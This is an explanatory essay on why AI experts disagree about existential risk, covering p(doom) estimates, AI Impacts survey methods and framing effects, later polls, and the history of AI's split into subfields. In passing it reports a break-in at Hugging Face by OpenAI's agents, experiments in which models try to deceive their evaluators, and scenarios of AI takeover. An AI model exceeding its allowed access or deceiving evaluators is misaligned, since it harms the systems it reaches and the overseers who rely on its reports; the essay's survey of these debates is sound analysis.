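# Why experts disagree so widely about the risks of advanced AI

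## What do experts on advanced AI disagree about, and who counts as an expert?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether the technology could one day cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. The chance of either outcome is called existential risk. The debate is mostly about advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people across most intellectual work. Many researchers estimate the existential risk from AI as a single percentage, informally called p(doom).

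Experts' percentage estimates of the risk range from almost zero to near certainty. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun are a useful first comparison because both worked on the technology itself. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. In September 2026, a BBC presenter asked Hinton whether he put the odds of AI wiping out humanity, perhaps within ten years, at more than one in ten. He answered, "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," and said it was "very foolish" to assume a figure as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*

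LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). In the interview, however, the "zero concerns" are about a run of incidents such as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, not extinction. He gives no percentage in the interview, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a 2023 post in which he put the probability of extinction below 1%. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) quotes him calling it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" and lists the estimate of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, as 99.99%.

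Hinton has given different numbers at different times. In another interview, reported by Fortune, he put the chance that AI systems "take over" at 10% to 20% and called that a "wild guess". A takeover need not kill everyone, so this is a different event from the one the BBC asked about. In 2024 he put his personal estimate of the existential threat at "more than 50 percent", in a remark quoted in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from the advocacy site If Anyone Builds It. His lower figures make some allowance for people who disagree with him. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, has complained that the 10% to 20% figure isn't based on science or research. Hinton replied in a Guardian interview, which DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* relays in Chinese, that he gives a number to convey that the danger is real and serious, not to make a forecast. He compared the risk to a car with a 10% chance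 of rolling over, which nobody would get into.

### Timing, danger and priority

People who compare such numbers often treat three disputes as one. Experts disagree about when, if ever, advanced AI will arrive, how likely a catastrophe would be once it had arrived, and how much effort the danger deserves now, given what else people could do with the same money and talent.

*Munk AI debate*, a commentary on a public debate about whether AI poses an existential threat, has an example that separates timing from danger. If astronomers found a giant meteor on course to hit the earth in 2123, nobody would refuse to call it an existential threat because the date was far off. The example can be extended to two astronomers who agree on the date and the damage but disagree about priority. One wants to start building a defence this year, while the other would leave the job to engineers of the 2080s,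 who will have better rockets.

According to that commentary, the debaters did not keep to this separation. All four and the moderator kept arguing about large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) and how far off more capable AI was, which was not the motion. Even LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist on his side, disagreed about this. LeCun thought his own research programme might lead to far more capable AI, while Mitchell expected it to fail as well.

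A single p(doom) combines how soon someone expects advanced AI with how dangerous they think it will be. Suppose one researcher sees a 20% chance that advanced AI arrives within some period and a 50% chance that its arrival ends in catastrophe. Another is sure it will arrive in that period and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. Both report a p(doom) of 10%, though they disagree about both timing and danger. Conversely, two people with the same view of the danger will report very different numbers for the next decade if one expects advanced AI in five years and the other in fifty. Bengio has proposed asking instead about better-defined events whose sequence could end in catastrophe, which would at least help show where experts disagree.

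The dispute about danger is largely about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Some writers use a more demanding definition, such as the one in Field's glossary, which requires AI systems to reliably pursue human values and interests. A system that satisfies its owner could fail that test by doing a lot of harm to everyone else. Axios lists two broad routes to catastrophe. In one, people use a very powerful system as a weapon, and aligning it with the user's intentions offers no protection. In the other, people lose control of the system, and the danger depends entirely on whether it is aligned.

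Hardly anyone in the debate thinks today's chatbots are about to end the world. MyJoyOnline reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% but called the risk from existing models "low". He fears later systems that can improve themselves. This is long-term risk, which means harm expected from AI systems more capable than today's, whenever they arrive. The term is a little misleading, since Hubinger thinks such systems may arrive in a few years.

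In a passage quoted in the forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, LeCun takes a position on all three disputes. He writes that worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI today is like worrying about the safety of turbojet engines in 1920. This is a point about timing, since superhuman AI does not exist yet. He then predicts that engineers will make AI safe by iterative refinement, as they did with cars and aircraft, and that their mistakes may hurt some people but "will not wipe out humanity". This is a claim about danger, and it needs its own support. Finally, he considers the whole discussion idle until someone has a semi-credible design, which is a judgment about priority. The comparison with aircraft works only if people survive the early failures and can try again. Hinton denies this in an interview relayed by DoNews, where he says that if AI goes wrong and takes over, humanity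 gets no second attempt. Whether humanity would get one is a crux between the two men, meaning a question whose answer would change a person's view on the main dispute, and it does not depend on when superhuman AI arrives.

Experts also disagree about which harms should take priority, and some of the people in this dispute may have no p(doom) at all. Some researchers think present harms deserve more attention, meaning harms from AI systems already in use, such as discrimination, fraud or unsafe products. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of AI, said of the extinction warnings of 2023 that "a lot of this is more rhetoric than grounded analysis", in the AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023). Other worries don't fit well under either present harms or extinction. One of Field's respondents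 thought it a misconception that catastrophe must come from a rogue machine, and pointed to damage that builds up slowly through fake news, rising inequality and autonomous weapons. LeCun also sees dangers in AI. TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, quotes him as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will come to mediate what people read and hear.

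An expert can think that the risks of advanced AI are exaggerated and still want competent people to study them. Field's survey of 111 AI experts gives a rough idea of how common this is. Among the respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, while 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. These shares add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them held both views. Another of Field's statements, that artificial general intelligence "is too far away to be worth worrying about", combines timing and priority. Someone who disagrees with it may think that the technology is close, or that it is distant but still worth worrying about.

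Even people who agree about the danger can disagree about what to do. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct. But Coxon accuses both companies of gambling with people's lives and has suggested a temporary ban on making AI more capable, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Hubinger still works at Anthropic and thinks the company is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superhuman systems.

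### Who the experts are

Nobody has watched advanced AI arrive, so nobody is an expert on its consequences the way a cardiologist is an expert on heart attacks. Hinton conceded to the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The people journalists and survey-takers call "AI experts" come from several groups, each with good knowledge of a related subject.

The largest surveys go to researchers who have published at machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS. These researchers know from their own experiments how learning systems behave, which methods work and where they fail, but most know only one branch of the subject well. Yampolskiy, whom Field quotes, calls AI researchers "typically sub-domain experts" in areas such as computer vision or pattern recognition, and adds that a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert. He is hardly neutral, since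 he puts the risk at 99.99%, but his point about specialisation does not depend on that estimate. Publishing work on image recognition gives a researcher no particular insight into whether governments would notice a dangerous system in time.

Engineers at AI companies see new systems before the public does, and they know about training failures that never appear in journals. Coxon, for instance, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text. Outsiders have trouble checking this knowledge because confidentiality limits what engineers may show them. It is also narrow, since an engineer at one firm knows little about what its rivals are building, and training a model takes different skills from containing one. LeCun told Forlini that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity, and he blames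 the Hugging Face break-in on badly designed test environments.

AI safety researchers study how to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control, often with more capable systems in mind. They have firsthand knowledge of experiments in which models try to deceive their evaluators, and they know the theoretical arguments about what much more capable systems would do. But the systems that worry them most do not exist, so they must extrapolate from weaker ones. Field found that the safety researchers in his sample were slightly less familiar than other respondents with some standard machine-learning concepts, while the others had rarely encountered the theoretical terms used in safety research.

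AI ethics researchers study fairness, accountability and the social effects of AI, mostly in deployed systems. They can show, for example, who lost a job interview because of a faulty screening program and how the company responded to complaints. This is evidence of how institutions handle AI under commercial pressure, which matters for advanced AI because some of the same institutions would be in charge of it. It is much less useful for judging what a system beyond human ability could do.

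Two further groups come from outside the field. Economists know how firms adopt new technology, who gains from it, and what competition pushes companies to do, which is especially relevant if AI labs are racing each other. But they don't usually study how the models work internally, and their historical data come from technologies that stayed under human control. Superforecasters are people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate, and they are usually not AI specialists. They are good at weighing evidence and at not being swayed by a persuasive story. However, they earned their records on questions that events later settled, and nobody has a record of accurate forecasts about human extinction.

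Some people belong to more than one of these groups. Hinton is an academic who worked at Google until 2023. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and now has his own company, AMI Labs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with the researcher Paul Christiano (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). His estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome therefore comes from someone who is both a safety researcher and the head of a company that sells AI. Whether a reader counts a given estimate as expert opinion depends on which of these roles the reader considers. The choice of groups also matters, because Field compared academics, people in industry and safety researchers, and his results don't cover ethicists, economists or forecasters.

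### Five candidate explanations

Why would informed people end up so far apart? Researchers and the disputants themselves have offered several answers, which do not exclude one another.

- Experts may know different things because their fields are separate. If each group trains, publishes and meets apart from the others, it can lack facts and arguments that another group takes for granted.
- Jobs and funding may direct attention to some questions and away from others. Some observers read Hubinger's warning as "fear marketing" weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports, and one can raise the same suspicion about people whose products would sell better if nobody worried.
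- People with certain views may choose certain fields, so that safety research attracts the worried and product work the unworried. LeCun has a hostile version of this, in which many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push" that comes from effective altruism, a philosophical movement much occupied with the risks of AI.
- Experts may start from different assumptions, which evidence about present systems does little to shift. Field found two clusters of belief among his respondents, one that pictures future AI as a controllable tool and one that pictures it as an uncontrollable agent.
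- The surveys may exaggerate the gap, because respondents read "doom" in different ways, answer for different periods, or decide whether to reply at all according to how much they already care. If wording and sampling produce most of the spread, the other explanations have little left to explain.

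## How far apart are the experts, and how much of the gap comes from the way they are asked?

Hinton, LeCun and Yampolskiy are famous partly for their views on AI risk, so their disagreement is a poor guide to what researchers in general think. Better evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. Since 2016 it has run four large surveys of people who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes the largest, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023.

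### Who answered in 2023

The team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the journal JMLR. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15% among people with working addresses. Each person saw only a random selection of the questions, to keep the questionnaire short, so many of the results are based on far fewer than 2,778 answers.

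The low response rate matters if people who worry about AI are more likely than others to answer a survey about its future. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the results, a reader named lilly argued that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about risk, so they may never have opened the survey and would probably have given different answers.

Grace and her co-authors had tried to prevent this. Their invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. In a pilot, they offered $50 to one group and nothing to another. The paid group replied at a much higher rate, so they extended the offer to everyone. The 15% response rate is not especially low for a large survey. An analysis they cite found that surveys sent to more than 20,000 people can be expected to get about 10%.

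In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Grace argues at greater length that the results are not explained by worried people being more likely to take part. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and many of them probably left before the third page, which was the first to mention human extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Grace also checked the respondents who had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, since they are unlikely to have taken part out of worry. Their median estimate of existential risk was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. At least one known bias runs in the opposite direction, because researchers who studied for their first degree in Asia replied less often and gave higher estimates. A better-balanced sample might therefore have given slightly higher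 estimates.

These checks guard against bias in the median better than in the spread. A modest surplus of worried respondents hardly moves the median, which is the middle answer, but it could noticeably increase the share of very high estimates. Of those who responded, 10.3% described the social impacts of such machines as a particular interest. Nobody knows how the 85% who did not respond would have answered. A sceptic may also point out that the survey's two funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both support work on AI risk. AI Impacts replies that much of the money was paid to respondents to reduce this kind of bias.

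### The spread, and what it is made of

The general extinction question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who received it gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of these answers ran from 0% to 70%. Roughly one researcher in twenty therefore answered 70% or more.

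The mean is three times the median because an estimate can't fall below zero but can rise far above 5%. Suppose eleven researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 25, 50 and 70%. The median is 5% and the mean is nearly 17%, much as in the real survey. The two highest answers make up about two-thirds of the total. If they were 25% and 30% instead, the mean would drop to about 11% while the median stayed at 5%. The median is the better guide to where the typical researcher stands, but it doesn't show how high the top estimates go. The mean takes those estimates into account, but few respondents would accept it as their own view.

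Kauk put the same question to 241 large language models. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This apparent consensus probably comes from the models repeating published surveys and other human writing, and people do not share it.

Although the answers ranged from 0% to 70%, most respondents were not confident that the outcome would be good or bad. In another question, the team asked everyone to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist one day. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the worst. Sixty-four percent of respondents gave some probability to both extremes. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes were more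 likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to the extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to the extremely good one.

The mean answer doesn't show how much researchers disagree with each other or how uncertain each of them is. A mean of 16% could come from every researcher answering 16%, in which case all of them would be uncertain and none would disagree. It could also come from 16% of researchers answering 100% and the rest answering 0%, in which case nobody would be uncertain and the two groups would disagree completely.

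The real survey falls somewhere between these extremes, and a standard formula shows roughly where. If we pick a respondent at random and then let a lottery decide whether the catastrophe happens, using that person's probability, the variance of the result is p(1 − p), where p is the mean estimate. With p = 0.162, it is about 0.136. The part due to disagreement is the variance of the estimates. Kauk gives their standard deviation as 23 percentage points, and 0.23 squared is about 0.053. Disagreement therefore accounts for about 39% of the total, and individual researchers' doubt about their own answers accounts for the other 61%. Other measures would give a different split, but theories about separate fields or company money only have to explain the disagreement, because the doubt would remain even if all researchers had the same training and employer.

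### Has the gap narrowed?

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results 21 months later, in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, describes the survey in detail. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. They analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people they had invited by mistake. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where the survey finds its names.

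The table's figures for the first three surveys come from Grace and colleagues, and those for the fourth come from Portfolio. Respondents, taken together, gave each milestone a 50% chance of being reached by the year shown.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | All occupations automatable | Median answer to the general extinction question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | not asked |
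| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

The expected date of HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by 13 years in the fourteen months between the second and third surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Researchers evidently changed their minds about timing without becoming more worried about danger. On the question with five outcomes, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016.

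The doubling of the last median, from 5% to 10%, probably reflects a small change of opinion. In 2023, 47% of those who answered the general question gave at least 10%. Half the answers were 5% or lower, so at most 3% were between 5% and 10%. People like round numbers, and a shift of a few respondents in every hundred was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. In 2024 the share at 10% or above was 51%, for three versions of the question combined. The mean answer to the general question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Medians this low also vary between surveys that should agree. In 2019 a different team asked NeurIPS and ICML authors about the same five outcomes, and their median for the extremely bad one was 2%.

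None of these figures shows researchers moving closer together. In 2024 almost half put the risk below 10%, while 26% put it at 25% or more. The confidence band around the HLMI forecast was much narrower in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey, but Grace and colleagues warn that this reflects a larger sample, which estimates the average more precisely, and not a convergence of views. Researchers also remain split over how fast AI should advance. In 2023, 39% said faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% said slower progress would. A year later each side had 34%, and the share who preferred "much slower" progress had grown from 5% to 9%.

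### The polls of 2026

One of several polls from 2026 surveyed 59 AI safety leaders in February. Its median was 25%, compared with 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. At least part of the difference very likely comes from who was polled. People who lead work on AI safety often chose that work because they thought the risk was high, so their median would very likely have been above that of conference authors in any year. This is a selection effect, a pattern that arises because certain people choose a field or a survey.

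In October the technology site Cybernews conducted an online poll of 103 researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints, which other scientists have not yet reviewed. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 30.4% found it highly plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half (48.5%) still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. These answers can't be converted into a p(doom), because "plausible" has no fixed probability and a major risk need not mean extinction.

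Reports of such polls can differ even when the data are the same. Playtech's headline reports that almost 40% of researchers want a slowdown. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently writing about the same poll, reports that more than half favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Both can be right if enough respondents wanted to stop altogether. With only 103 respondents, a result of 40% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, even if Cybernews had chosen them at random. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers in November. Its margin of error could reach 14 points, and the sample covers only one region.

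Estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people at a Harvard event on the subject, who answered nearly the same extinction question as the researchers surveyed in 2023. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, and their mean was 50.5%. Some of the difference may come from small changes to the wording, the use of ranges instead of free numbers, or AI's progress in the two years between the surveys. But the attendees had also chosen to come to an event about AI and extinction, so they were not a representative sample of any wider group.

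Samples of insiders have the same weakness. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026) reports on filmed interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda put it at at least 10%. Palisade Research, the nonprofit that made the films, found participants through its own contacts and admits that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

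A more formal study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), drew on 272 experts, of whom 98.9% had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Only nine worked at a frontier AI company. The experts ranked risks by priority, so their answers should be compared with those of other risk specialists, not added to a series about the average researcher.

### How the wording moves the answers

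A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording or format of a question. Grace and colleagues looked for such effects by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question. The groups should therefore have held roughly the same views, so a large difference between their answers must come mostly from how the question was asked.

The biggest difference in the 2023 survey is between questions about tasks and questions about occupations. Respondents asked about HLMI, which covers every *task*, gave a 50% date of 2047, while those asked about every *occupation* gave 2116, almost 70 years later. In 2024 the gap was still 56 years. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do all tasks should be able to do all jobs, or very nearly. The researchers don't know what causes the gap. One possible reason is that the second group first had to think about truck drivers, surgeons,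 shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. A concrete job may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not. The first group was also told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which may have made their dates earlier.

The format of the question also affects the answers. Half of the respondents were asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half were given three future dates and asked how likely HLMI was by each. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second group's within 34. The choice of format can therefore double a researcher's apparent timeline. Even 34 years is shorter than the 37 years that the two formats combined produced in 2022, so the move towards earlier dates looks real, although neither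 estimate is very reliable.

Answers to the extinction question changed less with the wording, but they were logically inconsistent. One version asked only about catastrophe caused by human inability to control future advanced AI systems. This is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than the general case. Yet its median was 10%, against 5% for the general question, and 51% of respondents gave it at least 10%, against 47%. Naming a cause may make the event easier to picture. A third version set a limit of 100 years, and the share giving at least 10% fell to 41%, as one would expect.

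The answers to the general question and the one about five outcomes are similarly puzzling. The mean was 16.2% for the first and 9% for the second, although both medians were 5%. The second figure should if anything be higher, because that question assumes that HLMI arrives and its worst category covers other disasters besides extinction. Perhaps people who must divide 100% among five outcomes remember to leave room for the good ones. Some respondents may also be able to imagine a loss of human control that isn't extremely bad. In either case, the mean is much more sensitive to format than the median because it depends so heavily on the highest estimates.

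The most extreme framing effect comes from people who are not AI experts. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace's paper cites, college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Some of them first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than the others' by a factor of almost a million. If researchers were equally suggestible, the same framing would lower their 5% median to about 1 in 20 million, and the 5% figure would mean almost nothing.

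AI Impacts gives some reasons to doubt that respondents had a tiny number in mind and wrote down a larger one. Someone whose real estimate was one in a million would, if forced to choose a whole percentage, write 0% or 1%, and it's hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. Many respondents answered 10% or 50%, which is even harder to explain this way. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and had presumably come across other rare risks, gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. These arguments work well against that explanation, but less well against the possibility that some people had no number in mind and made one up to fit the answer box. Karger's result has, as far as Grace knows, appeared only once, and it is about laypeople, so it leaves open how researchers would answer if they were shown the lightning odds.

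Surveys can also measure worry without asking for a probability. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, between 43% and 46% thought scenarios of powerful AI with the wrong goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 83% thought so about the spread of false information. In 2023, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks come to a large extent, or almost entirely, from misunderstandings of AI research. A journalist could use these figures to report that the field dismisses the danger, or use the 51% who put the risk at 10% or more to report that it is alarmed. The figures are compatible, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still spend more time worrying about fake videos, which already exist.

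### A forecast about forecasters

Readers of a report sometimes misunderstand a question that the respondents understood. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions, gave its expert panel, LEAP, three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. Because measurement alone won't settle which scenario came true, the institute asked the experts to predict what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each one as the closest match. For the rapid scenario, the average prediction was 23% of the panel.

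The institute's report first presented this number as an ordinary probability. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated it that way on his blog, writing that the average expert saw only a 23% chance of the scenario. The institute changed the text after criticism from a writer known as titotal. According to the new version, quoted in a comment under the forum post *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the rapid scenario fits best.

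The correction matters because two experts with very different forecasts can produce the same published number. One may be certain that progress will be moderate, but expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid anyway. She sees no chance that most of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Another may think there is a 46% chance that half the panel will choose it and a 54% chance that nobody will, which also gives an expected share of 23%.

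The misreading also affected the apparent gap between groups. Wladawsky-Berger lists the 23% under a heading that contrasts the panel with the leaders of AI companies, who expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. The 23% doesn't show how likely the experts thought rapid progress was, though the panel's other forecasts may well support the contrast.

### What remains when the question stays the same

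Framing effects can explain why two surveys report different averages, but not why people who read the same question disagree. In 2023, the 1,321 people who read the general extinction question gave answers from 0% to 100%. Making the question more specific reduces the disagreement surprisingly little. The version with a limit of 100 years removes differences over the period, but its median was still 5%, and 41% of respondents answered 10% or more. The question about five outcomes removes differences over whether HLMI will arrive at all, yet 42% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5% and 38% put it at 10% or more. Disagreement about timing therefore can't explain most of the spread.

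Some of the gap may still come from how people interpret the event. AI Impacts concedes that nobody knows how much of the stated probability is for literal extinction and how much is for severe disempowerment. One respondent might count a world in which AI systems run everything and people live comfortably, while another might count only human extinction. Carelessness must also play some part. In the questions about dates, 206 participants gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible because an event can't be less likely to have happened by a later date. There is no reason to think all the answers about extinction were more careful. Asking the same people again a month later would show how much of the spread is guesswork.

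Vague wording and careless answers are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because experts also disagree about events that are much easier to define. One example is whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous open problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. In the LEAP forecasts that Wladawsky-Berger reports, the top quartile of experts put the chance at 81%, and the bottom quartile put it at 30%.

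Disagreement does shrink, at least between groups, when the event is close and easy to measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of that year. The median was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The same groups differed more on when AI would manage eight-hour tasks, with medians of 2030, 2028 and 2037 respectively. The gap is wider still on extinction, even between groups with relevant skills. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

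## How did AI research split into separate fields, and what did the internet business change?

The AI Impacts surveys treat people who publish at NeurIPS, AAAI and a few other venues as one population, but for much of the field's history they formed several separate groups. Neural network researchers felt more comfortable outside AAAI, the main American association for AI, whose members mostly worked on other methods. If experts disagree about advanced AI because they belong to separate fields, it helps to know when the fields separated and what kept them apart.

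Herbert Simon, Allen Newell, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, who founded the leading AI laboratories at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford, all wanted to reproduce human thought in general. In 1960 Simon predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations" (quoted in Thomas Haigh, *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, Communications of the ACM, 2023). This is close to what the surveys now call HLMI. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks the goal of human-level intelligence attracted most researchers to AI for its first sixty years (blog post, 2018).

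### Growth, cuts and new names

Popular histories blame the end of this common programme on two collapses in funding, one in the 1970s and one in the late 1980s. Haigh accepts only the second, because AI kept growing in the 1970s despite cuts. Britain's research council commissioned a report from the mathematician James Lighthill to justify withdrawing money from the country's most important AI laboratory, in Edinburgh. In 1973 the US Congress barred ARPA, the military agency that paid for much of American AI, from funding work without a direct military purpose. Yet SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Pamela McCorduck, whose *Machines Who Think* Haigh calls the first major history of AI, counted ten pioneers in 1956 and nearly 1,000 people at the international conference of 1977.

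In *How to Put the Pieces of AI Together Again* (2006), Aaron Sloman writes that AI began to fragment in the 1970s because the number of researchers was rising and more and more problems turned out to contain deep problems of their own. Someone working on how a computer could find the edges of objects in a photograph had enough to read without following new work on planning.

Lighthill's report probably also encouraged researchers to specialize. He approved of practical work on industrial automation and of computer models of the brain, but opposed funding a general science of machine intelligence that would unite the two. A specialist could accept that advice more easily than someone who claimed to study intelligence in general.

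Some of these fields had never been part of AI. Hirst (2006) notes that language processing developed in computer science, speech technology in electrical engineering, and document retrieval in library science, each with its own methods. American funding agencies took the first steps to bring them together, and the three fields held their first joint conference in 1993.

The second collapse was real, and it followed a commercial boom. In the 1980s companies rushed to buy expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of rules taken from interviews with specialists. The computer maker DEC claimed that two such systems saved it more than $40 million a year. In 1984, while the boom was still growing, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case in which the money ran out and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects". Much of this had happened by the end of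 the decade, as Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024). The rules needed constant upkeep. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and few other companies could afford a similar team.

Attendance at AI conferences fell from its peak in 1986 until about 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. Two general conferences had dominated before the decline, but by the time attendance recovered, researchers had spread over about a dozen conferences on subjects such as robots, computer vision and neural networks. *Between the Booms* (2024), Haigh's next column in Communications of the ACM, gives these figures and quotes Brooks complaining in 1991 of "a retreat into specialized subproblems". Many people avoided the name "AI". Companies sold rule-based programs as "business logic", and IBM did not regard its speech recognition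 research as AI.

Neural networks stayed outside mainstream AI for even longer. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with a single layer of adjustable connections can recognise only a limited range of patterns. Extra layers remove the limit, but researchers did not yet have a good way to train them. In her widely used 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich dismissed the approach in two sentences because earlier attempts had failed. Supporters of neural networks carried on, often in engineering or psychology departments, and called their subject pattern recognition or machine learning. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio did much of their work in this tradition. As late as 2011, when the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine-learning specialists to join its programme committee, few were interested.

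### A dataset, a score and a ranking

Speech recognition research had a poor reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter comparing its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. He wrote that the field's engineers built elaborate systems that either did very little or failed obscurely, and that nobody learned anything from them. Liberman writes in *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary published in 2010, that the letter led most American companies and universities either to leave the field or to restrict themselves to very limited tasks, such as recognising isolated words from a small vocabulary.

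Jelinek, who led IBM's speech research from 1972, answered Pierce by having his group compare rival programs on the same material and let a computer calculate the score. When Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA (formerly ARPA) in 1986, he made whole research groups compete in this way.

In the common task method, an organiser publishes a shared set of examples with the correct answers, such as recordings with transcripts, and every team uses them to train its program. The organiser sets other examples aside for a test, and a computer ranks the teams by how many mistakes their programs make on it. Researchers call such a test a benchmark.

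Suppose the best speech recognition program gets 20 words in every hundred wrong. A team that reduces this to 19 can publish the result and make a good case for its next grant, and nobody has to agree about what understanding speech involves. Another team may have an unfamiliar idea that would reduce the errors to 5 after ten years' work, but until then its program gets 30 words wrong and comes last. So the sensible choice for a young researcher is to improve the leading program slightly.

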